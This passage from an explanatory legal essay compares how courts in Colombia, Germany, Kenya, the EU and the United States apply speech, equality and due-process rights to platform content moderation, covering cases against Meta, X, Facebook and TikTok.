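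The orders mostly concern future users. Meta's *Colombian Constitutional Court* (2026), which reproduces the court's conclusions as ordered, lists them in full. Meta had 15 days to set up a channel through which Colombian courts can notify it of lawsuits. The first round of this case had failed because nobody had notified Meta properly. Within three months, Meta had to revise its terms so that people in Colombia who lose an account can learn why, how long Meta keeps their data and how to challenge the decision. It also had to put its policies on nudity and sexual services in one place, in Spanish. The court only urged Meta to clarify its rules on implied sexual content and strikes, and invited it to publish regular reports on moderation in Colombia.

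Meta must also apply its rules transparently and consistently to Gómez's current account, but it keeps the power to moderate, which the court called essential for stopping child pornography and sexual exploitation. The court did not strike down the nudity policy or require Instagram to accept everything that Colombian law permits. Justice Natalia Ángel Cabo, who wrote the judgment, said in remarks quoted in OBSERVACOM's *Historic ruling in Colombia on platform content moderation* that platforms may set rules, but the rules must be transparent and users must have a clear process.

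On 6 April 2026, Meta reported on its compliance. According to *Meta Submits a Report to the Constitutional Court* (jhoanbaron, 2026), the company had opened the channel for court notices, published guidance on contesting account closures and brought its terms and standards together in its Transparency Center. It did not confirm that it would publish the reports on Colombian users. These changes make the rules easier to find, but they do not show whether moderators now treat similar photographs alike. The same day, Meta said it had asked the full court to annul the judgment and was awaiting a decision.

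### A journalist's profile picture

Another chamber of the court reached a similar view about X in May 2026, in judgment T-131. PPC Land (2026) describes the case in detail. Melquisedec Torres Ortiz, a Colombian radio journalist with more than 67,000 followers, changed his profile photograph to one of the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado in January 2025, around the time Nicolás Maduro began a third term as Venezuela's president. He kept his own name on the account, but X suspended him for impersonation. He complained four times and received only automated acknowledgements. In March X wrote to him in English that the suspension would stand, without giving further reasons. Meanwhile at least two accounts were impersonating him, one by replacing the final zero in his username with a capital O. He could not report them because he was suspended.

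X restored the account nine days after he filed a tutela, again without explanation. The court therefore upheld the lower courts' decision to reject his complaint as moot, but still examined X's conduct. It held that the photograph was political expression by a journalist. X paid him a share of its advertising revenue and so already had his identity card and bank details, which gave it good reason to check whether he was really impersonating someone. Preventing impersonation was a reasonable aim, but X should have warned him, explained its decision and given him a real chance to respond before making the suspension permanent.

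The court told X to consider a user's circumstances and the purpose of a post in future, and to observe minimum standards of due process. It refused to award damages, make X set up an independent review committee or suspend the platform in Colombia. The Gómez judgment had required due process of foreign platforms eleven months earlier, although PPC Land calls this ruling the first to do so. Unlike the first case, the second involved a decision that, according to X, a human moderator had reviewed. The review did not help X, because the moderator had apparently missed the context and nobody had listened to Torres Ortiz.

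### Germany and the Digital Services Act

German courts have reached a similar result through contract law. On 29 July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice decided two cases in which Facebook had deleted posts about migrants as hate speech and restricted the users' accounts. The German constitution's basic rights bind the state, so the users could not sue Facebook directly for violating their freedom of expression. But judges must take those rights into account when they interpret private law, an approach known as indirect horizontal effect. German contract law voids standard terms that unreasonably disadvantage the other party. To apply this rule, the court weighed the users' freedom of expression against Facebook's freedom to run its business.

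The court held that Facebook may ban speech that the criminal law allows if it has an objective reason. However, its terms had to commit it to notifying users of a removed post, at least afterwards, and of an account suspension in advance. It also had to give reasons, let the user respond and then decide again. Facebook's 2018 terms contained no such commitment, so the relevant terms were void and Facebook had to restore the posts. The users did not have to prove that their posts complied with the hate speech rules. A company can therefore lose in Germany because its procedure is unfair, even if it might have been entitled to remove the post.

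The EU's Digital Services Act later created a related duty in every member state. Since February 2024, Article 14(4) has required online platforms of all sizes to enforce their terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with "due regard" to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. These rights come from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so users do not have to argue about whether the Covenant binds companies.

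It is unclear how much Article 14(4) requires. A court could interpret "proportionate" as requiring something close to the full necessity test, or only that the platform consider the user's rights before deleting a post. The wording also concerns how a platform applies its restrictions, so one could argue that the platform may adopt any restrictions it likes. On that reading, a ban on all nudity could be lawful even if enforcing it against a picture about breast cancer was not.

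Users may do better with the Act's more specific provisions. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, against X, which had made his account harder to find after he posted about a proposed EU law on child abuse images. The court relied on his contract with X and on the Act's rules about giving reasons and providing a point of contact, so it did not need to settle what "due regard" means.

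### A Kenyan claim about ranking

These companies had all restricted a user's own speech, but a case in Kenya concerns people harmed by speech that Facebook allegedly promoted. Abrham Meareg's father, an Ethiopian chemistry professor, was the subject of hostile Facebook posts during the war in northern Ethiopia, and attackers shot him dead in November 2021. Meareg, another Ethiopian and a Kenyan rights group sued Meta in Nairobi in December 2022. The company's moderators for the region worked in Nairobi, and the plaintiffs claim that there were far too few of them and that Facebook's ranking algorithm spread incitement. They want changes to the algorithm and a compensation fund.

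Kenya's Bill of Rights is unusual in applying directly to private parties. It "binds all State organs and all persons", so claimants do not need to prove subordination, as they would in Colombia, or find a suitable rule of contract law, as they would in Germany. The constitution also makes ratified treaties part of Kenyan law, which gives the Covenant a more direct role. In April 2025 the High Court ruled only on jurisdiction, holding that it could hear the case even though Meta is an American company. To win on the merits, the claimants still have to prove that the ranking contributed to the harm, which is harder than proving that a company deleted a post.

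### The American exception

Meta had good reason to argue that Gómez lived in Miami, because the First Amendment to the United States Constitution protects free speech only against the government. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by the conservative media organisation PragerU that YouTube had violated its free speech by restricting its videos, because YouTube is not part of the state. To show that a social network can resemble a public square, the Corte Constitucional cited American rulings against Donald Trump for blocking critics on Twitter. But those rulings concerned a president's use of his account, not the platform's decisions, and the Supreme Court set them aside after he left office.

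In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided on 1 July 2024, the US Supreme Court treated much content moderation as the platform's own expression. Texas had barred the largest platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had limited how platforms could treat political candidates and news organisations. Both states also required platforms to explain individual removals. The Court sent the two cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a company that selects and arranges posts for a feed such as Facebook's makes protected editorial choices, as a newspaper does. A state may not override those choices to create what it considers a better balance of opinion, so a platform's freedom of expression can defeat a law meant to protect its users' expression.

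The Court did not decide whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether it applies when a platform lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful, because it is less clear that a person has made an expressive choice. If other courts share her doubt, automated moderation could have weaker constitutional protection than human moderation.

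Later decisions have used the reasoning both for and against platforms. In August 2024 a federal appeals court allowed part of a lawsuit against TikTok over the death of a ten-year-old girl who had attempted a "blackout challenge" that its algorithm recommended. The court reasoned that if the recommendations are TikTok's own speech, the statute that shields companies from liability for other people's content does not cover them. A week later another appeals court found that California was probably violating the First Amendment by making platforms report how they moderate categories such as hate speech. A US state could face the same objection if it required the kind of moderation reports that Colombia's court invited Meta to publish.

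### The same closure under different laws

Colombia, Germany, Kenya and the United States are all parties to the Covenant, but their domestic laws apply these rights to companies differently. Suppose Instagram closed an account like Gómez's in each country, with the same uninformative notices. In Colombia, the owner could win on expression, equality and process. In Germany, she would have a good case about notice and the chance to respond, even if some of her photographs had broken the rules, but might find unequal treatment harder to prove. In Kenya, she could rely directly on the Bill of Rights. In Florida, she would have no constitutional claim against Instagram and would have to look for a claim in the contract Meta wrote.

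Future rulings could change how the three rights apply to platforms. If Colombia's full court annuls the Gómez judgment, the effect will depend on its reasons. A finding that the case belonged in another country's courts would limit who can sue, whereas a finding that due process does not apply to moderation would remove the main protection that both Colombian judgments gave users. In the EU, the Court of Justice could make Article 14(4) a strong right by holding that users can sue under it and that "proportionate" includes the necessity test, or leave it weak by requiring only that platforms consider users' rights. A Kenyan ruling for the claimants would extend the three rights from deleted posts to ranking. In the United States, a decision upholding a duty to explain removals and hear appeals would give users some procedural protection while leaving platforms free to choose what they publish.

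No court in these cases has yet tested the automated decision itself. To show that an equally accurate classifier would have left the post up, a claimant would need evidence that only the platform is likely to have. The Gómez judgment suggests a way to overcome this problem, because the court drew conclusions from Meta's failure to produce the deleted posts. If a court did the same when a platform refused to produce its test results, companies would have a strong reason to keep and disclose them.
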